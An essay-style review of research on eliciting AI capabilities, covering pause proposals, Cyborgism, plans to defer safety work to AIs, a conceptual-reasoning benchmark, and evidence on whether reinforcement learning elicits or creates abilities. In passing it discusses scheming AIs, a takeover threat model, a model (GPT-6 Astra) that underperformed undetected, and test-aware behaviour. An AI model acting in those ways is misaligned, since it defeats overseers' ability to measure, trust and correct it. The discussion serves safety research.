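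Christiano's estimate that sharing results does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm depends on this. If the world is only a tenth as likely to act well on the results as Christiano supposed, the good falls to between 0.5 and 1 times the harm. Nobody has measured that likelihood. OpenAI's precautions with GPT-6 Astra suggest it is above zero, but the company still released the model in September 2026, which is far from the drastic slowdown Soares had in mind.

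Soares called visibility into capabilities "weakly-necessary" and thought it could help if done well and hurt if done badly. He did not conclude that people should stop measuring, and he answered "No idea" when asked whether the funding would be good overall. He also thought evaluations could help set sensible limits on capabilities and check that people keep to them, although he didn't expect anyone to use them mainly for that. His doubts are therefore a reason to withhold support from evaluation work until there is a plan, but they don't show that elicitation itself is dangerous.

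### What a pause would do about elicitation

Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work in MIRI's governance team, set out what such a halt might look like. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. The draft is the most detailed guide to how a group that favours a pause would treat elicitation.

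The draft focuses on training. It measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, and prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval from inspectors and may use only approved techniques, but smaller runs have no oversight. Sixteen of the AI chips common in 2025, which together cost about $500,000, would take roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the draft explicitly excludes prompting from its definition of "methods used to create frontier models".

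On those rules alone, MIRI would seem to oppose training but allow most elicitation. But according to the commentary on the draft's research article, a ban would have to cover all research that might increase the capabilities of AI systems, including advances in the algorithms used for inference, which means running a finished model. An ordinary prompt would presumably still be allowed, but a new technique that made models far more capable by searching through many possible solutions could well be banned. States would then also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing work on it.

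This extension follows from the draft's logic. Researchers estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a limit on training alone weakens over time. Scher and colleagues worry even more about sudden jumps, such as an innovation that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because these might come with little warning. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also restricts large training runs first and sensitive research afterwards, on the grounds that large runs are not the only source of rapid gains.

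The case for counting elicitation as capabilities research is also strongest during a pause. Today an evaluator's new scaffold is a small addition to an enormous commercial effort. If governments had stopped large training runs, finding better ways to use old models would be one of the few remaining means of making AI more powerful. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more training than the draft would permit, and the public can download many of them. Alfour expects that people may first notice the overhang after a pause has begun. He hopes that by then they will understand it well enough, and have the means, to withdraw models if necessary.

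But a pause also makes the knowledge more valuable, because somebody has to decide where to set the limits. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They used the performance of existing models to judge which amounts of computing power appear safe. If those models can do much more than anyone has seen, the limits are too high, and the only way to find out is to elicit more from them. A commenter on Alfour's essay argued that evidence of hidden abilities in old models would also help campaigners show how early a red line has to come.

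The draft treaty addresses this by letting its technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits and by providing for tests of new models within the monitored range. Strong elicitation could continue under supervision without a public contest for the best score, which would avoid much of what Alfour objects to in METR and AI Village. No such body exists yet, and the draft's research rules are unfinished. In an online discussion, a member of the team said they had no good answers about the details of the treaty's article on research.

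The draft also depends on a judgement about existing models that only elicitation can test. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that using existing models did not obviously seem likely to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially, so it was reasonable to control training but not use. Companies have released much stronger models since then. If the judgement no longer holds, a pause would also have to restrict how people use existing models, which the team considers more invasive and harder to verify than controls on training.

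## The view that it depends on which capability is elicited and who uses it

A ban on new ways of using models would treat a tool for philosophers much like a tool for autonomous hacking. *Cyborgism*, which Nicholas Kees wrote with Janus in 2023, treats them very differently. It predicts that a powerful autonomous agent will eventually take control from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. In the meantime, it proposes getting as much useful thinking as possible out of language models without hastening that takeover. Proposals from 2026 are selective in another way, taking the arrival of AI agents as given and focusing on which of their skills should improve first.

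### Keeping a person in charge

*Cyborgism* starts from four weaknesses of base models. They don't pursue goals, they lose coherence over long documents, they have no information about their present situation beyond the prompt, and their output varies wildly between attempts. Turning a base model into a research assistant requires fixing all four, but the essay regards each fix as a missing piece of a dangerous agent. It applies the same argument to systems that only answer questions, because to answer hard questions well, a system has to try to be right, break the question into parts and keep track of them, and an agent needs the same skills.

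The essay therefore proposes leaving the models' weaknesses alone and having a person supply what is missing. Erratic output is bad for a commercial chatbot, which has to avoid terrible answers, but it suits a researcher who needs one good idea and can discard the rest. A model with no lasting point of view can also look at a problem afresh each time, or reason from a premise most people would refuse to consider.

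Loom, Janus's branching interface, grew out of frustration with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that gave the public its first access to GPT-3. The game couldn't store alternative continuations, so Janus wrote a program that operated many copies of it through a web browser and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Loom added the branching tree and can shade words by the probability the model gave them. Janus usually branches again within a paragraph. The largest resulting tree has about 10,000 pages, with about 300 in its longest branch.

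Users can control a model's output more than one might expect by choosing among possible continuations, without typing anything. Choosing one of eight continuations supplies up to three bits of information, as much as answering three yes-or-no questions, so a hundred such choices supply up to 300 bits.

*Cyborgism* argues that this is safer than using an agent because a base model only predicts how a text will continue and doesn't steer it towards an outcome. The person's preferences direct the work. An agent would have its own preferences, hidden inside the network, and could influence the research without anyone noticing.

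The evidence that this helps is mostly anecdotal, as the essay admits. Janus found GPT-3 too weak to contribute much directly to alignment research, and valued it mainly as a way to learn about language models through long use. For example, Janus wrote about step-by-step reasoning in 2020, about two years before most of the field recognised the technique. Such foresight is useful to a safety researcher, but step-by-step reasoning is a general way of getting more from a model, and an AI company can use it just as well.

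### The failures the essay feared

Kees doubts that people can easily make AI more useful without making it more of an agent. He compares the problem to improving a missile. A better shape and finer aiming help only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind perfectly. A computer that corrects the missile's course in flight overcomes this limit by giving the missile a little goal-directed behaviour. Many improvements to AI work the same way, so a project that sets out to help researchers can end up doing ordinary capabilities research.

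This might happen with Loom, because a user who tires of choosing between branches will be tempted to record the choices and train a system to make them. Each choice shows which continuation a person preferred, and companies already use human judgements like these in reinforcement learning. As more people use a tool that keeps them in charge, they produce more data that could be used to automate their part.

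The main concern in the essay is that capabilities researchers would adopt the same tools. Differences between the two fields might reduce this risk, since alignment research is wordier and more philosophical, whereas capabilities research relies on trial and error and gets results quickly. But people who have made progress without thinking very deeply may gain a great deal from thinking better. The essay suggests avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, but says such barriers will probably work best for tools that don't help much. If the barriers fail, it recommends keeping tools private or abandoning the project.

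Developers have since used reinforcement learning to turn models into capable agents, which is much of what *Cyborgism* advised safety researchers to avoid. A safety researcher who refuses to build agents now delays developers much less than in 2023, and misses out on more useful help by working only with base models. The worry about who adopts a tool remains more relevant, because it applies to any method that improves thinking.

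### Choosing which skills come first

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny plan for a time when people hand nearly all safety work to AI systems. The systems would align their successors, deal with outside threats and make strategic decisions, while remaining open to correction by humans. *Cyborgism* aimed to prevent any such transfer of control. Greenblatt and Stastny also think it would be very risky and would much rather have more time, but if there is no more time, they think it is probably the best option available.

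They would hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be schemers, meaning AIs that secretly work against the people in charge. Systems about as clever as top human experts might also run more than 30 times as fast as people, so waiting for cleverer ones would gain little.

But a weak system can do the job only if it has the right skills. Greenblatt and Stastny want it to handle messy conceptual problems, anticipate safety problems, and make sound decisions when feedback is poor or absent. These skills may lag behind because companies already have strong reasons to improve AI systems at work they can check quickly. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* similarly forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities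 research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a model its author calls highly uncertain.

The order of events matters as well as their speed. Suppose AI would become good enough to automate safety research in 36 months and dangerous enough to take over in 38. That leaves two months to use the automated research. If selective work brings the first date forward to month 24 and the second to month 34, that period grows to ten months. A plan that relies on AI labour gains eight months, but a campaign for a pause, or one of Soares's 25-year pieces of research, loses four.

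Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable. They are much less keen on improving elicitation across the board, which they say "would clearly accelerate AI progress" if it worked well. They might consider it late in the transition, if nothing else could remove an obstacle to safety work. They therefore support some elicitation research but agree with Alfour about the effect of the most general kind.

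In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai proposes improving a different skill, strategic judgement. He hopes that AI systems with enough of it would recognise that they cannot yet build more powerful successors safely. They could then persuade people to pause and help arrange the pause. Dai previously concentrated on making AI better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier because its aims are clearer and it builds on simpler kinds of planning that developers already know how to train.

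The plan requires the systems to be aligned already, and Dai warns that strategic skill would otherwise help them take over. One commenter pointed out that many people already understand the danger of building superintelligence but can't coordinate the world to stop. Others expected strategic skill to improve along with general capability anyway. A related suggestion, to build tools that improve the strategic thinking of human groups, would bring Dai's aim closer to *Cyborgism*.

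### Eliciting better arguments

A team now at Redwood Research is trying to put selective elicitation into practice. Chi Nguyen, a member of the team, described its project as measuring and improving conceptual reasoning "through elicitation". Conceptual questions, such as whether free will exists, have no easily checked answer and no agreed method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by argument.

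The team first wanted AI to help with acausal research, which studies how agents that cannot communicate might still cooperate by reasoning about each other's decisions. It also expects better conceptual reasoning to help AI safety more than it helps capabilities research. When Nguyen wrote, the team's immediate goal was to build a critic, a system that reads an argument and writes a high-quality objection to it.

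The team couldn't score models on whether they reach the right philosophical conclusions, so it scores how well they judge arguments. One example in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), concerns an attempt to derive a moral duty from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
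3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One weak objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts rated the objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The model's assessment was long and orderly but didn't closely examine the point that mattered. Cooper and colleagues found that a few-shot prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes, so the models' poor performance was partly due to elicitation.

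By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two smaller tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives two things together a higher probability than one of them alone. The other has questions about decisions in which somebody has accurately predicted what the model will do, or in which the model deals with near-copies of itself. The argument test makes up 60% of the index and the other two 20% each.

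Experts don't agree perfectly, so the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score about 85 on the argument test. Epoch AI, a research institute that also publishes the results, says this corresponds to a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' average ratings. With perfect scores on the other two tests, the ceiling for the index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, at 73.6.

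Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects models to start reaching the ceiling of the argument test in about a year. Conceptual reasoning is therefore improving without much special effort, which limits what the project can add. The project could still help by making this improvement happen sooner, if the order in which models gain skills matters as much as Greenblatt and Stastny think.

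It also matters who uses the results. The team built the index with Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most powerful models. The work can therefore influence the systems that safety researchers will use, but a developer can also use a measure of conceptual reasoning as a training target. People have to request access to the main dataset, a restriction of the kind *Cyborgism* recommended, but this doesn't separate safety from capabilities work inside a company that does both. Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, has said that the team plans to publish posts that argue properly for this kind of work.

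### The objection from shared bottlenecks

A critic of such proposals argued in 2026 that the skills AI lacks for safety research are largely the ones it lacks for AI development. In both fields, models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. A method that removes these weaknesses would speed up both kinds of research. That would leave less time for work that can't be hurried, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how countries use AI chips.

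The critic also doubts that elicitation can be confined to one subject. Asking a model to think step by step, a seemingly modest way to get more careful answers, helped with many kinds of task, and training on logic problems has improved results on unrelated mathematics tests. Even if a method worked only for philosophy, somebody might adapt it to AI research.

Some evidence suggests that improving a model at one skill doesn't always improve it at others. Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without the "thinking" modes that developers train to reason at length. They measured how often a model put two objections in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when the expert saw a large difference in quality. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most differences were small compared with the uncertainty.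 Their best guess is that developers train these modes mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

But this is evidence about transfer from checkable subjects to philosophy, and the critic worries about transfer in the other direction. In the same paper, newer and generally stronger models also tended to judge arguments better. That fits the idea of a shared underlying ability, although it could also mean that companies improve many separate skills at once.

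The critic's other main objection is that trusting models will be harder than making them skilled. Models still flatter users, act dishonestly and depart from the character their developers intended. A model that is brilliant at alignment research is little use if nobody can tell whether it is doing its best. The critic expects conceptual skill to improve anyway as models become more capable, and would rather work directly on alignment problems, such as models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

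Greenblatt and Stastny agree that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty, but their plan mostly assumes that other work will deal with it. They also think conceptual skill and good judgement could plausibly make up a high fraction of the remaining difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's ability to underperform undetected supports the critic, since a tester could mistake unwillingness for inability. This concern is weaker for a model that critiques arguments, like the one Nguyen's team is building, than for a system that makes strategic decisions for humanity. A reader can check whether an objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument is sound without trusting the model that wrote it, but can't check strategic decisions that way.

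### Whether three convenient claims fit together

People who defend selective elicitation sometimes say that it cannot help AI companies much, since they have already spent billions looking for improvements. The critic replies that nobody can comfortably hold three claims at once:

- The safety-relevant skill is quite easy to improve.
- Improving it also improves AI development.
- Companies have already found the easy improvements to AI development.

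If the first two claims are true, a small safety team can find an easy improvement to AI development. This contradicts the third claim, that no easy improvements remain.

The argument works against anyone who makes the third claim about all of AI development, but a defender can narrow the claim. Companies may have searched thoroughly in areas like programming, where they can check results automatically, and neglected philosophy because they can't do that there. A small team could then make quick progress on philosophical argument, and some of that progress could also advance AI development. This would be consistent with what companies have found elsewhere.

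A defender who gives this answer admits that companies have neglected messy reasoning, and so can no longer cite the billions they have spent as a reason to think that an outsider's discovery would be useless to them. Whether the work is worthwhile then depends on how much AI development relies on that kind of reasoning. The spillover may be small if development depends mostly on engineering and quick experiments, as *Cyborgism* and the forecast about automated research suggest, but it could be large if the critic is right that messy reasoning is a serious bottleneck.

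If these skills will arrive anyway, as the critic expects, then working on them now does less good but also less harm, because AI companies would have had the improvement before long. The critic argued that selective acceleration takes unnecessary risks when other work looks equally promising, and that those who do it should invite public criticism and decide beforehand how to handle dangerous findings. The critic didn't claim to be confident that selective acceleration does net harm.

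### Testing a method that improves philosophical argument

An experiment could narrow this disagreement. A team could write a prompt that includes several arguments with expert ratings and instructions to examine each premise separately before judging. The team would compare the same model's performance with and without the prompt. It would also need a control prompt that makes the model write just as much without the examples or instructions, because any gain might come from more computation per answer.

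The team would first have to show that philosophical argument had really improved. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their dataset the long objections they wrote are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak. A prompt could therefore raise the score by teaching the model to recognise an author's style. Comparing only objections from the same source would reduce this problem. Experts could also rate the model's new objections without knowing which prompt produced them.

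The team should next test whether the prompt helps with AI research. Programming tests are easy to run but would miss much of what the critic fears, since the shared weakness is supposedly in judgement about messy questions. It would be better to describe two training methods from an unpublished experiment and ask the model which one worked better. The team could also ask it which of several experiments would best explain a puzzling result, and have experienced researchers rate the answers. The tests should also include alignment problems, because a prompt that improves the model's philosophy but not its alignment research would do little for safety.

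Measuring side effects on distant skills is practical. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) covers a different kind of training, but it also reports how its models judge 747 objections from the argument dataset, with a margin of error.

A five-point gain may be large on one test and trivial on another, so the team could convert each gain into months of ordinary progress. If the prompt raised the argument score by as much as new models usually gain in eight months, but raised the AI research score by only one month's worth, that would be good evidence of selective improvement. Gains of eight months on the argument test and seven on the research test would support the critic. If the research score did not change, the team could conclude only that any effect was too small for the test to detect. Even a small effect could matter if every large developer adopted the method.

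Finally, the team should give an engineer who wants to speed up AI research a few weeks to replace the prompt's philosophical examples with technical ones. The original prompt might help only philosophers even if the idea behind it helps everyone. The critic offered to reconsider if somebody could show a narrow skill improving without a general mechanism behind it, and a method that the engineer failed to adapt would be a good candidate.

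## Where eliciting a capability ends and building one begins

Few people would call a better prompt a new capability, and nobody would call training a larger model from scratch elicitation. Much of the work that safety researchers argue about falls between the two, and the hardest case is the reinforcement learning that turns base models into reasoners and agents. People can draw the line in at least four ways, which give different answers even for simple cases. A researcher who promises to stay out of capabilities research may therefore be promising much less than a colleague assumes.

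### Four possible tests

The simplest test is whether the method changed the model's weights. Anyone with the weights from before and after can check this without working out what the model could already do. But the test doesn't measure how much the method achieves. A few minutes of fine-tuning that makes a model more polite would count as building, while a scaffold that turns a chatbot into an agent able to break into computers would count as elicitation.

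Another test compares the computing power a method uses with the computing power used to train the model. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for the techniques they surveyed typically took less than 1% of the original amount, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The largest share, about 10%, was for fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text. With any threshold above that, every technique in the survey would count as elicitation. The same method also becomes more likely to count as elicitation as models grow. The survey estimated that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so a $5 million fine-tuning run would have been 10% of that. The same run on a model that cost $500 million to train would be only 1%, though it might improve the model just as much.

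The test closest to the ordinary meaning of "elicit" is whether the ability was already there. Li and Liu (2026) try to make this test precise in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so strictly speaking it can already write almost anything, including a proof that nobody has found. Li and Liu therefore define a model's "accessible support" as what it can produce in practice within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Elicitation is training that makes behaviour inside the accessible support more likely, and creation is training that enlarges the support. They offer no single way to measure accessible support, and what falls inside it changes with the budget.

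The last test is whether the method also works on the next model. This is roughly Alfour's concern, and it comes closest to what people worried about acceleration want to know. Nobody can be sure of the answer until the next model exists.

### Running the tests on the same cases

Four cases show how much the tests' results differ. The first is a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the second is a scaffold that lets a model act as an agent. In the third, developers apply reinforcement learning to a base model. In the fourth, they run an old model in a scaffold, save the transcripts of its successes and train a new model on them.

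| Case | Weights changed | Compute relative to training | Ability already present | Method carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | Eliciting | Eliciting | Eliciting | Building |
| Agent scaffold | Eliciting | Eliciting | Depends on whether tools count | Building, if the scaffold is general |
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | Building | Depends on the length of the run | Disputed | Building |
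| New model trained on old transcripts | Building | Building | Depends on which model is meant | Building |

The step-by-step prompt counts as elicitation on every test but the last. It needs no training, and models sometimes reasoned this way without it. But developers later trained models to reason step by step, so someone who cares mainly about acceleration could reasonably call the prompt one of the more important pieces of capabilities research of its time.

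When a model works through a scaffold, it is hard to decide whether an ability belongs to the model or to the two together. Suppose an agent has to look up the nationality of a film's director. It must search for the film, read the director's name and then search for the director. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, point out that if the agent may search only once, no number of fresh attempts can make up for the missing second search. The model may have been able to write both queries all along, but it could not have finished the task. Li and Liu list tool use among the ways to expand what a model can reach, so by their definition a person can create a capability without changing the model's weights.

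In the transcript case, suppose an old model in a scaffold tries to repair 1,000 faulty programs and succeeds with 200. Developers train a new model on those 200 transcripts, and it learns to repair programs without the scaffold. The old system already had the ability, but the new model may not have had it before this training. Training on the transcripts may account for very little of the new model's compute. In one technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, training a small model on a larger model's explanations took about 2.5% of the small model's training compute. Whoever wrote the scaffold only elicited an existing ability, but the transcripts became training data for the next model.

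The right test therefore depends on who is applying it. Tests based on weights and computing power suit a law because an inspector can check both. They are little help to a researcher deciding whether to publish a scaffold, who would do better to guess, even roughly, whether the method will carry over.

### Counting attempts

To find out whether a model already had an ability, researchers usually let it try many times. They report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

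pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate of a single attempt to 60%, does that count as elicitation?

There is a good case that it is. If an automatic check exists, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, a user could run the old model 100 times and keep whatever passed. That would succeed more often than one attempt by the trained model. Without a check, the user has about two right answers and 98 wrong ones, and no way to tell them apart.

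Longer tasks make it harder to call the change elicitation. If a job needs ten steps of this difficulty and one mistake ruins it, the old model will finish about once in 10^17 attempts and the trained one about once in 165. Nobody could find the old model's ability to do the whole job by sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities, because making a model better at sub-tasks it can sometimes solve builds chains of reasoning that were absent before. But a scaffold could do some of this too. If it checked each step and allowed 100 attempts at it, the old model would finish the job about 24% of the time.

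Li and Liu explain mathematically how training can produce such a jump without adding anything new. Developers often reward right answers while penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the ideal outcome of this training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). Going from 2% to 60% raises the odds from 1:49 to 3:2, a factor of 73.5, which requires a β of about 0.23. The same factor would leave an answer with zero probability at zero, and would raise one that started at one in a billion to only about seven in 100 million.

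The formula describes an ideal case, and many training recipes now leave out the penalty. Experiments are needed to find out whether real training behaves the same way.

### The evidence that reinforcement learning elicits

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks of the final answer or program. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and were given up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples that might have helped the base model.

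The pattern was the same in mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the models they started from caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. One series of results comes from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, on 821 competition problems that the researchers had kept out of its training:

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
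|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. The pattern was less clear on an easier set of problems, where the trained model was slightly ahead even at 256 attempts after 150 steps (97.2% against 96.2%). It fell behind with further training.

On the 2024 papers of AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained counterpart solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, but loses some others. They also tested distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts they were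 given, so they think distillation can add something new. For the transcript case, this suggests that who wrote the transcripts matters a good deal.

Lucky guesses are a problem with the method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It concludes that the training does encourage correct reasoning.

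Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and read some of the solutions themselves. For 24 of the 25 hardest school word problems that the base model solved, at least one solution was properly reasoned. On AIME the count was 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. These samples are small, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Guessing probably explains part of the result on the hardest mathematics and much less of it elsewhere.

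### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. The 2025 ProRL paper introduced a method for running reinforcement learning much longer, and claimed that such training can greatly extend a model's reasoning in areas where the starting model was weak. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues tested the models the ProRL team released, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks.

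They found more loss than expansion. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's claim about weaker areas. Graph-colouring puzzles show that performance can improve greatly without any expansion. ProRL solved 96% of the hard ones in a single attempt and the starting model only 12%, but both solved them all when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead even at the largest number of attempts tried.

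ProRL's starting model had already learned from the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, which complicates these comparisons. Some of what ProRL "already had" therefore came from earlier post-training. Someone who compares the final model with the original base model might conclude that the whole process created more new capability than Wu and colleagues found in its last stage.

Clearer cases of expansion come from tasks that the starting model can barely do. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model that handles images as well as text to find its way through mazes. The starting model never solved a maze of five or more steps, even with 512 tries at each. Training raised the length it could manage from two steps to about six. For a single maze, 512 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 0.6%, but the model failed on all the mazes of that length.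 It is hard to call this elicitation unless the word covers anything a model might do by accident.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added abilities only when pre-training had left the task largely uncovered and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pre-training already covers a lot of school and competition mathematics, so the first condition isn't met there. If that is right, the early studies found elicitation partly because they tested mathematics.

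Agents may be another exception. Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, then gave the trained agent and the starting model 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Of 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the trained agent solved 81 and the starting model 77. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, both solved 84. Zhai and colleagues describe the gain on search questions as a real expansion of what the agent can do, but the margin is thin. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

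Zhai and colleagues also trained a third version of the model to imitate expert demonstrations on the same 200 training questions, and it solved only 73. The agent that learned by trial and error solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved one that the agent missed. Yet they found that training had shifted the agent towards strategies the starting model already used, and had mainly improved how it put the retrieved information together. The result can therefore count as building a capability if one looks at solved problems, or as eliciting one if one looks at strategies.

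### Why a few examples can make the difference

The training method explains part of the pattern. In the common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and the algorithm makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 2% success rate and groups of eight, this happens about 85% of the time. For a problem the model almost never solves, it happens nearly every time, so the model learns almost nothing from the problems that would require a new ability.

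Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get round this with a small amount of teaching. They used up to 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, picked 20 problems near that edge, trained the model briefly on a teacher's worked solutions, and then went back to reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

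*Select and Improve* (2026) found something similar in an artificial setting, where a model had to solve several small algebra problems in sequence, using each result in the next. When fine-tuning had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without any such examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

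These results are a problem for the compute test, which measures only the amount of computing power. Twenty worked solutions add almost nothing to the compute used in a training run, but they may determine whether the run elicits an existing capability or creates a new one.

### How little has to change

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what reinforcement learning changes in a 4-billion-weight base model. Training raised the share of 120 AIME problems the model solved in one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model habitually opened its answers with the word "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with the same word and changed nothing else, it solved 13.2%, recovering about 35% of the gain.

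They then let the trained model choose the next token (a word or part of one) wherever its most likely token differed from the base model's. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote everything else. The combination solved 18.4% of the problems, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training. The researchers could not get the same benefit from fixed rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait". Most of what training had added was therefore knowledge of when to change course, which the base model didn't have in a form that a prompt could elicit.

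*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also reaches a mixed conclusion. It examined 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the expected form. But when the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, and they think some of the gain came from better reasoning.

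*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked patterns of internal activity associated with reasoning. Most of the patterns that training strengthened were already in the base model, but 13 had no measurable link with reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. Training may have built these from scratch. That wouldn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because a model can develop new internal mechanisms and still solve the same set of problems, only more reliably.

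For mathematics on small open models, most of the gain looks like elicitation if we judge by which problems a model can ever solve. The case for creation is stronger where the starting model hardly ever succeeds, or where small steps add up to a long task. None of these experiments used the largest models. Companies train those for longer and on a wider range of work, much of it with tools, so the mathematics results are a poor guide to what that training does. Calling the training elicitation also doesn't settle whether it is safe, because raising a model's success rate at a dangerous task from 2% to 60% matters a great deal even if the model already had the ability.

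### Where laws and pauses have drawn the line

The best-known call for an AI pause applied only to training. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute said in the letter that it was not seeking a pause in AI development in general. The proposed pause would not have covered AutoGPT, which appeared that spring and needed no new training.

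European law uses something closer to the compute test to decide who is responsible for a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a certain share of the original training compute, usually given as one third. At that level, none of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would make anyone a provider, and prompts and scaffolds use no training compute. The EU's Code of Practice still calls for developers to use good scaffolds and fine-tuning when they test their models for safety.

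A relative threshold also grows with the model. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold of one third is about 33 times the cap on further training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which sets one fixed limit for every existing model. MIRI's limit suits people who want to stop capabilities from advancing. The European threshold is useful for deciding whom to hold accountable, but it is not a judgement about which changes are dangerous.

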